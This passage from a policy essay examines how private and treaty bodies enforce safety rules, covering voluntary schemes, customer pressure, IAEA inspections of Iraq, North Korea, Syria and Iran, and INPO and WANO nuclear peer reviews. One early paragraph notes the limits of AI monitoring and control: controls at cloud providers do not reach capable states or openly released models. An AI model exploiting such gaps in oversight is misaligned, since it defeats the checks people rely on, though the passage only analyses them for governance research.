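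Members can also leave when a rule becomes burdensome, which limits how strict a voluntary scheme can be. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission offered supervision to large investment banks that no agency had legal power to regulate. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the financial crisis of 2008, saying "voluntary regulation does not work". Cafaggi and Renda, in *Public and Private Regulation*, count this as a failure of private regulation. But a public agency had created the programme, so its failure is better evidence against letting firms choose whether to be supervised than against private overseers.

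A non-governmental body can reach outsiders through a gatekeeper, a business whose services they need and which does not itself profit from their breach. Scott gives the example of American authorities using banks to enforce the ban on internet gambling when prosecutors could not reach the owners of servers abroad. Companies that rent out computing power might act as gatekeepers for AI. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are in use, and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Controls at a cloud company also have no effect on people who run an openly released model on their own machines.

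Another limit is that buyers often cannot judge how safe a supplier is. A customer can tell whether synthetic DNA arrived on time and has the right sequence, but not whether the supplier would have turned away a terrorist. The customer has to rely on a certificate, which is weak evidence of safety if the body issuing it seldom catches cheats. Poor detection therefore lowers p immediately, and can also lower M as customers learn that members are no safer than other suppliers.

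The model also includes only the firm's own gains and losses, which may be tiny compared with the harm it could do. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion of damage. Preventing it is worth $10 million a year to society. A firm with assets of $100 million cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. It would reject a $1 million precaution even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost. A private body could make the precaution compulsory for members, but an expelled firm would lose at most the value of its membership, however many people it endangered.

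### When customers do the enforcing

The threat of expulsion is only as strong as the value of membership. Maurer (2017), in *Self-Governance in Science*, looks for the source of that value in the economics of particular markets. He had outlined the argument in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, in The Regulatory Review, where he wrote that self-governance seems to work only where there are big customers whose suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins.

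A supplier with thin margins and high fixed costs, such as the cost of keeping a factory open, needs a steady flow of orders. If a large customer leaves, the supplier must still pay those costs from fewer sales, and its small profit may turn into a loss. The customer has only the nuisance of finding another supplier, so it can demand safer methods just as it demands lower prices.

Big customers can enforce a safety standard without all of them agreeing to it. Suppose a market buys 100 million units a year, and a factory costs $9 million a year to keep open and earns $1 on each unit before that cost. If buyers of 92 million units insist on the standard, sales to the other buyers earn at most $8 million, which cannot keep one non-compliant factory open unless those buyers pay more. If the insistent buyers took only 80 million units, two such factories could survive. Once buyers of a large enough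 share of the market insist on the standard, a supplier has to accept it or leave the industry.

Canned tuna fits this account well. After reports in the 1980s that tuna boats were killing dolphins, the largest canning company announced that it would buy only tuna caught by a dolphin-safe method. Its two main rivals quickly followed, and the three had 84% of American sales. Most suppliers found it cheaper to use the new method for all their customers than to run two sets of facilities. Maurer credits private initiatives with a 97% fall in dolphin deaths worldwide, although American law and diplomacy also aimed to reduce them. In the timber trade, by contrast, large home-improvement chains agreed to favour certified wood, but house builders, who operate in a more competitive market, kept buying the cheapest wood they could find from small landowners.

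Big customers also need a reason to use their power. Maurer finds one in oligopolies, markets that a few large sellers dominate. These companies often compete on quality and reputation instead of price, so they fear that a scandal will drive shoppers, whom he calls a "shadow electorate", to a rival. The companies may share control of the standard with suppliers, who know what is feasible, and with campaigners, whose approval the public trusts. Each group can influence the rules by threatening to leave. Sometimes a group does leave and founds a competing standard. This wastes effort but can settle arguments about cost, because a company cannot easily call a precaution unaffordable when a competitor already takes it.

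The risk of deliberate misuse may even strengthen the customers' position. A terrorist needs to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence only once, so a supplier takes on much of this risk as soon as it opens, however little it sells. If the supplier would be blamed for an attack, the risk acts like another fixed cost and makes a small, non-compliant business harder to sustain. This effect disappears if the supplier expects nobody to trace the attack back to it.

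Maurer's conditions are hard to meet for dangerous technologies. Large drug companies might insist that their DNA suppliers screen orders, but households usually cannot choose their electricity by the quality of the reactor that generated it. Customers also care most about dangers that could embarrass them. The victims in the tuna campaign were photogenic and shoppers could understand the label, but the public may never hear about a near miss in a sealed laboratory.

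### What studies of private enforcement have found

Researchers have paid more attention to how private bodies write rules than to how they enforce them. *Transnational private regulation* (Verbruggen and Paiement, 2017), a survey of the field, treats robust enforcement as essential if private rules are to be more than a "paper exercise". Scott concludes that enforcement happens largely out of sight and depends heavily on markets and personal networks. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell a strict body from a lenient one, which damages the credibility of both. He adds that public regulators also handle many minor breaches quietly, so comparing private practice with an ideal of open and consistent state enforcement would be unfair.

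The most critical evidence comes from MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). The organisation spent a decade studying 40 international bodies in which companies and civil-society groups set standards together, including the forest and marine schemes. It interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. The bodies could achieve good results when their corporate members wanted to change, but could do little to protect people's rights otherwise. Their methods for detecting abuses were inadequate, and few of the bodies gave the people at risk a say. Of those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making board, only 13% included affected populations.

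MSI Integrity also notes that child labour and forced labour continue in industries that these bodies cover. This shows that the schemes did not solve the problem, but not how much worse it would have been without them. A reply on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* page argues that four of the bodies have highly developed accountability mechanisms, but admits that all four are far from perfectly consistent. Both assessments can be true, because a body can have a good complaints procedure and still lack the power to make a reluctant company obey the result. MSI Integrity sees more promise in programmes that workers design themselves and that include legally enforceable standards, which a company cannot simply choose to stop following.

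Private enforcement may also work better when a government could step in. *Gorillas in the closet* (Verbruggen, 2013) examines whether private enforcers in advertising and food safety need that background threat. It concludes that public intervention remains important, and that it helps most when public and private rules have overlapping aims, the enforcement system is well designed, procedures are fair, and the two sides manage and share information. Sharing is especially difficult for a safety body that promises its members confidentiality, and a regulator cannot act on findings it never sees.

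## What have nuclear inspectors answerable to states been able to enforce?

The private bodies described so far usually need a government's support for their penalties to be effective. The IAEA has always had that support, and 35 governments sit on its Board of Governors. The Board has found six states in breach of their safeguards obligations. Romania and Libya had already disclosed their own violations. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran resisted, so they are the best test of what treaty inspectors can enforce. Inspectors eventually established much of the truth in all four countries, but the UN Security Council forced only Iraq, which had just lost a war, to surrender its programme.

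### From a safeguards agreement to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in the country. The state declares its material and the facilities that hold it, and reports changes. Inspectors compare these reports with what they can count and measure, and use seals and cameras to detect anyone moving material between visits.

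Material accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. For each period, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At most power stations, fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so no material should be unaccounted for. Accounting is harder at plants that handle liquids, gases or powders, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1%, or 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. Enough plutonium for ten bombs could therefore go missing without exceeding the margin of error, so inspectors cannot rely on accounting alone at such a plant.

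The main concern with uranium is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much within a month, and reminded Iran of this when a check was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

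If the evidence is inconsistent, the Board can find that a state has broken its agreement, or that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing. Neither finding requires proof of a bomb, so a state cannot avoid an adverse finding simply by keeping inspectors out. The Board may then refer the state to the Security Council, though it sometimes waits for months in the hope of a settlement.

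Sanctions then need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was accounted for. But they missed a large secret weapons programme, part of which was at Tuwaitha, the research centre they were visiting. Their routine access covered agreed points where declared material was present, and they had little opportunity to look elsewhere.

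After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991 by 12 votes to one, with two abstentions. It required Iraq to give up its material and equipment for nuclear weapons, and kept economic sanctions in place in the meantime. Inspectors could now go to undeclared sites. In June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, Iraqi forces held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

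The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July, and the Council unanimously condemned the breach in August. Over the following years the agency removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and destroyed key buildings and equipment. Inspectors have not had as much power in any other case, but the conditions were exceptional. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost the war, and the permanent members agreed on what to do.

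The discovery also showed that ordinary safeguards were much better at checking a state's declarations than at finding what it had left out. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to narrow this gap. A state that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the same site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal past work even after a government has removed the equipment.

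The Protocol is voluntary, so the states that most need inspecting can decline it. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols. The other eight were the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Pakistan and Israel, where the agency checks only selected facilities or material. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others with both agreements, it could confirm the peaceful use of only the material they had declared. The totals were similar for 2025, when the agency reached the wider conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to an EU statement (2026). Full assurance therefore covers well under half of the states with comprehensive agreements, although an unfinished evaluation does not imply that a state has done anything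 wrong.

The agency still does a lot of routine work for its budget. Nuclear Engineering International reported more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two for each. The agency has about 2,500 staff, of whom fewer than 300 are safeguards inspectors, and its regular budget for verification is very roughly €160 million a year. Most of the governments it inspects probably do not want a bomb, so their clean records are weak evidence of how many the inspectors deterred. The inspections do give neighbouring countries a reason to believe these governments, which a government's own promise could not.

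Inspectors later had a different kind of success in Iraq, where they gave governments accurate information but could not make them act on it. They returned in November 2002, when the United States and Britain were accusing Iraq of reviving its weapons programme. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards found that he had been right.

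### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before joining the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. The inspectors therefore had to establish whether the government had disarmed or had hidden some of its uranium.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examined years of operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and compared that estimate with the stock the country had declared. They also visited former weapons sites, interviewed staff and watched workers make the shafts for underground tests unusable. The agency found no sign that the declared stock was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme had survived.

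South Africa's government chose to disarm for its own reasons, but the agency made that decision believable. Without the inspectors' access to the plant's records and the people who had run it, outsiders would have had little reason to trust a government that had hidden six bombs. The same inspectors, using similar accounting methods, had much less success with a government that wanted to hide its programme.

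### North Korea leaves

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because one form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the separation took place. Samples from the plant suggested several operations over different years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared.

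In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions. China, which had voted against the referral, abstained when the Council voted on a resolution that only urged North Korea to cooperate.

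Bilateral diplomacy achieved more. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, and under a 1994 deal with the United States it froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, which lasted until the deal broke down in 2002 over American charges of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and again announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

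The Board referred North Korea to the Council once more in February, by 31 votes to none with two abstentions, but the Council imposed no penalty. It adopted sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the country had carried out five more tests by 2017. Enforcement weakened further in March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board in November 2026 that North Korea was expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, as the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani* (2026).

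Based on its measurements, the IAEA raised the alarm 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea then left the NPT, as a firm may leave a private body that catches it cheating. Other governments may still put pressure on a state that leaves the treaty, but the inspectors lose their access.

### Syria's missing reactor

Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria in September 2007. In April 2008, the United States published intelligence indicating that the building was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Their samples still contained particles of processed uranium that Syria had never declared. Syria blamed Israeli missiles for the particles and refused further access to the site.

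Inspectors had to build their case from those samples, satellite images, purchasing records and information from other governments. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June and referred it to the Security Council by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral. The Council took no action on it, though it did act over Syria's chemical weapons two years later.

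Israeli bombing had ended Syria's project before the agency knew about it, so the referral was mainly a way to demand answers. Syria began to give them only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The EU has welcomed recent contacts between Syria and the agency aimed at clarifying what Assad's government did.

### Iran from secret sites to the 2015 deal

An exiled Iranian opposition group publicised two undeclared nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002. Inspectors then uncovered almost two decades of undeclared work, including on enrichment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, by 27 votes to three with five abstentions. This time Russia and China voted in favour, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010.

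Iran kept enriching uranium under sanctions, but the sanctions gave it a reason to negotiate. In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, it agreed to keep at most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and enrich to at most 3.67%. In exchange, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

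The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. It also failed to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. The IAEA concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material and activities secret at three of these places, but could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards.

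On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The Board also found that inspectors could not verify that no material had gone missing, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

### Iran since the strikes

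The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi negotiated new procedures with Iran in Cairo that September. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites that autumn (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November, the day the Board demanded an account of its uranium. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped work once more. Its inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September.

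Inspectors can no longer check an alarming amount of enriched uranium in Iran. Just before the 2025 strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, all but 8 kg of which it had verified. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency should check it every month but has not done so for about a year and a half. It also does not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

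The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" designed to prevent a permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, which would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China dispute the procedure and regard the sanctions as expired.

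This dispute has made the sanctions harder to monitor. Snapback had restored the rules without a new vote, but the mandate of the expert panel for Iran needed one. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension, though 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) describes a sanctions committee that has no chair and cannot work.

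Eight days earlier, the Board had voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The finding of non-compliance was already 15 months old, but The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that a referral required a separate resolution. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral an "exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block further action. The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for immediate access.

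He had not obtained it by the end of November. Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening new attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential data. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to bombed sites unless it condemned the bombing, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

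On the first day of the 2025 strikes, Grossi said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he cited resolutions by the agency's members that treat such attacks as a violation of its Statute. The agency holds that Iran's duties under its safeguards agreement continue despite the attacks. Its legal argument is strong, and Iran's secrecy about undeclared sites began long before the strikes. But Iran's fear that detailed information about its remaining uranium could help an attacker is also reasonable. Iran has little reason to regard the process as impartial, because the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, co-sponsored the referral and sits permanently on the Council that would decide the penalty.

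### Does detection count without punishment?

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), which considers the agency as a model for overseeing AI, argues that enforcement depends on individual nations, especially the great powers. A defender of the agency could accept this and reply that its founders gave it the job of detecting breaches, not punishing them. On this view, inspectors are not to blame for North Korea's bombs, because states failed to act on the breaches that inspectors detected.

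The agency has a mixed record of detecting secret nuclear work. It missed Iraq's programme before 1991, an opposition group exposed Iran's main enrichment site, and foreign intelligence services identified Syria's reactor. North Korea is the only one of the four cases in which the inspectors' own measurements first revealed the deception. But inspectors usually worked out what had happened once they had a lead and some access, and the Additional Protocol has since given them better tools.

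Governments' responses depended much more on their interests than on the quality of the evidence. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 because all five permanent members were willing to, but it took no action over Syria's reactor. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 although inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme, and by then North Korea, which had expelled its inspectors, was close to having a nuclear weapon. It would be unfair to count these decisions as failures of inspection.

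The smoke-alarm defence leaves out how punishment affects detection. In the earlier model of expulsion, a firm weighs its chance of getting caught against what it would lose. A government protected by a veto may expect to lose little, so a better inspectorate raises its chance of getting caught without giving it much more reason to comply. It can also respond to an accusation by denying inspectors access, as North Korea and Iran did, which leaves the inspectors knowing less than before.

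Military force has not solved this problem. The strikes of June 2025 wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment and may have delayed any bomb by more than further inspections would have. But because of the strikes, the agency no longer knew where the uranium was. It believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, but it has no inspectors there to check.

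## How far did the nuclear power industry's own inspectors get?

Preventing reactor accidents is easier for inspectors than catching secret weapons programmes. The American nuclear power industry has run its own inspections since 1979, when a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The accident did little harm to public health but badly damaged confidence in nuclear power. Later that year, the country's power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants.

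The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), enforces the law, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) holds plants to a higher standard that it calls excellence. INPO describes its own work in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members.

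### How the institute works

An INPO team, which includes staff from other power companies, watches people at work in a plant and compares what it sees with written performance objectives. The team then discusses its findings with the company's chief executive. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public sees neither the findings nor the rating, but chief executives have seen one another's ratings at closed meetings, where a bad rating is embarrassing. Plants with poor ratings get extra visits.

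INPO also accredits the courses that train plant staff, and in this role it is a private body with state backing. A former NRC official told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and those of the member companies it oversees. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, such as scientists and educators, can comment but not make decisions, and no board member represents the people who live near the plants. Outsiders have very little representation compared with the forest and fish certifiers. INPO's claim to authority therefore rests almost entirely on its expertise and results.

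### Hostages and insurers

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explains why nuclear companies took the unusual step of inviting competitors' engineers to look for faults in their plants. An accident at one plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them, so every operator has a stake in the safety of the least safe plant. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which companies develop a shared industrial morality and press one another to live up to it.

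Later events support his premise. No German operator caused the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany still responded by suspending eight of its 17 reactors and voting to close them all by the end of 2022, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2014), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

American operators also share financial liability for each other's accidents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private insurance to cover harm to the public, and a shared arrangement raises the total available to more than $16 billion. Operators would have to pay into this arrangement after a large accident at any plant. With about 95 reactors in the country, each reactor's share would be something like $165 million, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

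Owners insure one another against damage to the plants themselves through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. McArdle (2020), in a presentation for the insurer, counted 79 members. The credit-rating agency AM Best notes that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, but has never done so.

A bad INPO rating can cost a power company money even though the ratings are private. INPO confirms that its evaluations affect what members pay for insurance. In 1984 the insurer NEIL required one company, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors.

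Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers reduce harm only when their inspections, prices and conditions outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects regulation by insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents, where ordinary market pressure is too weak.

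If, as Rees argues, an accident or scandal at one plant hurts all operators, they have a reason to correct a careless operator, but also a reason to keep the public from hearing about it. The careless operator also still saves money until something goes wrong.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO faced such an operator at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania station run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Such records are normally secret, but this one is public because the company's president, John Austin, sent it to the NRC. Austin (1988) enclosed a letter of 11 January from Zack Pate, INPO's president, to the head of a special committee of the company's board. Pate listed 31 events, beginning more than three years earlier.

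In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant was getting worse. Supervisors were unwilling to confront staff who fell below the standard, and plant managers believed their superiors would overrule them if they tried. The team reported this in person to the company's two top executives.

INPO returned ahead of schedule in December 1985 and rated the plant 5, its lowest category. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that the evaluators listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". He wrote again because management had been so defensive, and sent a small team to check on progress. After operators mishandled the reactor's control rods in March 1986, he met both executives privately.

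The NRC reached similar conclusions that June, and its chairman also spoke privately with Everett in November. When INPO evaluated the plant that autumn, it found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Neither INPO's visitors nor, it seems, the NRC's own inspectors had discovered this. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its control room more professional, told its managers about the sleeping, without result, and then went to the NRC. Witnesses later described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

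INPO had identified the weakness in management more than two years before the shutdown, but it had underestimated how far discipline had collapsed. Its evaluators visited only occasionally, and operators could stay awake during those visits, whereas the engineers who exposed the problem worked the same shifts as the operators they were watching.

### Going over management's heads

The shutdown did not immediately change the company's leadership. The board's special committee invited Pate to speak in August 1987, and he told its members that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed and probably would not. INPO's next evaluation put the plant back in the lowest category. When a team presented its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

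In December the company refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know" the facts. After a long argument, Austin let one INPO manager read the papers at headquarters. The papers made a pile about seven inches high, and nobody at the company had written an analysis of them.

In his January letter, Pate mainly blamed headquarters. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he wrote, but nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He doubted that the same managers would behave differently in new posts, and told the board to recruit enough outsiders to change the company's culture. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. After years of advising the company privately, INPO was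 now appealing to organisations that could hurt it financially or legally.

On 29 January Austin told the NRC that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. By then the company had hired 29 people from outside, 12 of them as managers or supervisors, and was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business. Everett and Austin both left in 1988. The NRC fined dozens of the operators, and the plant restarted in 1989.

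INPO's ratings, private letters and meetings had not been enough on their own. Management resisted them for more than two years while the plant kept running. The NRC's order stopped the reactors from earning money, but the company spent the following months treating the matter as a problem with its operators, and INPO did much to direct the board's attention to the executives. The letter cannot explain everything on Austin's list, since the company could hardly have recruited 29 people in 18 days. Most plausibly, the regulator forced the company to act and INPO helped focus that action on the executives. Had Pate sent the same letter in 1986, the board could have ignored it with few immediate consequences.

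Pate's view that the company was appointing too many independent checkers was also debatable. He thought they would weaken the authority of its line managers, and he suspected that resentment of the General Electric engineers had made the operators behave worse. That may be so, but without those engineers the operators might have gone on sleeping.

### Taking the model abroad

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 persuaded operators in other countries that their fortunes, too, depended on one another. In May 1989, as the Cold War was ending, Soviet and Western operators founded WANO at a meeting in Moscow and agreed to inspect each other. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta.

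Regaldo, who became WANO's chairman in 2013, stressed that every operator belonged even though membership was voluntary. Few private bodies achieve universal membership, which removes the problem of companies refusing to join, at least among those that already run commercial plants.

But WANO has less power over its members than INPO does. Decker and Rauhut (2016), in *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*, call its reviews "less-compelling". INPO deals with 22 companies. They share one regulator and a mutual insurer, and their chief executives can meet in one room. WANO has more than 130 members under many different governments, and for its first 25 years it gave plants no overall rating. Threatening expulsion would also be awkward for WANO, because expelling a member would end the universal membership it takes pride in.

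The treaty organisation, the IAEA, is no stronger in this field. It reviews a power station's safety only by invitation, and can then only make recommendations. Agency officials told GAO that member states had not authorised them to act as a safety overseer, and that they did not systematically track whether countries followed their review missions' advice. Only national regulators, not the private or the intergovernmental body, can shut a plant.

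### What Fukushima exposed

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, cut off its power and led to the destruction of three reactors. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. An inquiry for Japan's parliament found that the operator, TEPCO, and the national regulator had known that a tsunami could knock out the plant's cooling pumps and damage the reactor cores. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had known that TEPCO was doing nothing about the risk and had not made the company act.

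WANO's reviewers may have noticed some of the problems beforehand. Vladimir Asmolov, a Russian nuclear executive who became WANO's president that October, said that WANO and IAEA missions had identified weaknesses in Japan over the years and that the Japanese had not acted on them. WANO's reports are secret, so outsiders cannot check what its reviewers told TEPCO or how forcefully.

WANO's leaders were fairly frank about the shortcomings. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) summarised an interview in which Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, called the industry overconfident. He said WANO had absorbed the lessons of earlier accidents about operating reactors, but not those about designing them. Safety reviews also tended to assume that only one reactor at a site would fail. Although WANO's membership was universal, Stricker's presentation to the IAEA that June,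 *Lessons learned, WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (2011), warned of complacency among some operators and proposed following up on members that were not fully participating.

As an institution, WANO was more guarded. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* quotes its position that Fukushima "was not a failure of WANO", although the accident had exposed gaps in its work on emergencies, severe accidents, stored fuel and, to some extent, design. That position is too generous, because WANO exists to prevent such accidents and had left some of the relevant dangers outside its reviews, even though TEPCO was responsible for its plant and the Japanese regulator for enforcing the rules. Felgate (2012), WANO's managing director, was more willing to consider that it had failed. His *Post-Fukushima WANO* asked students to discuss whether it had, and listed earlier floods, storms and a tsunami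 at nuclear plants from which operators might have learned.

### The reforms of 2011

WANO's members unanimously approved reforms at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011, and WANO turned them into 12 projects. Nuclear Engineering International reported that WANO planned to increase its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014 to carry them out. The table compares the main changes with what WANO later said it had done.

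| Subject | Before 2011 | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant reviews | Every six years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Reviews of company headquarters | Not a regular requirement | Every member reviewed by 2018, then every six years |
| Overall rating | None | From 1 (best) to 5, given to chief executives from September 2014 |
| Emergencies and stored fuel | Largely outside reviews | Part of reviews |
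| Reactor design | Largely outside reviews | Reviewers check how operators manage it, but do not judge the design itself |
| Publication of reviews | No | No |

In 2018 WANO's chief executive wrote in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on* that the association had delivered all 12 projects. Its record on inspection is good, especially for a body that cannot tax its members or compel them to lend it staff. A more serious limit is that WANO will not recommend that a company alter a plant's design, though its reviewers can ask whether the owner understands the design and keeps track of changes to it. An important fault at Fukushima was in the design, because the seawall was too low.

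Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reported that members that did not comply would face sanctions. Yet none of the 12 projects that WANO (2015) described was a system of sanctions. WANO may punish members privately, but secret penalties cannot reassure the public or warn other companies' customers.

### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. In the early 1980s, they produced less than 60% of their potential output. INPO puts the median capability factor, roughly the share of its possible output that a plant was able to deliver, above 93% at the end of 2024. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows.

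Progress has not been steady, though. Scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO also admits that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving consequential events from the 2021 level.

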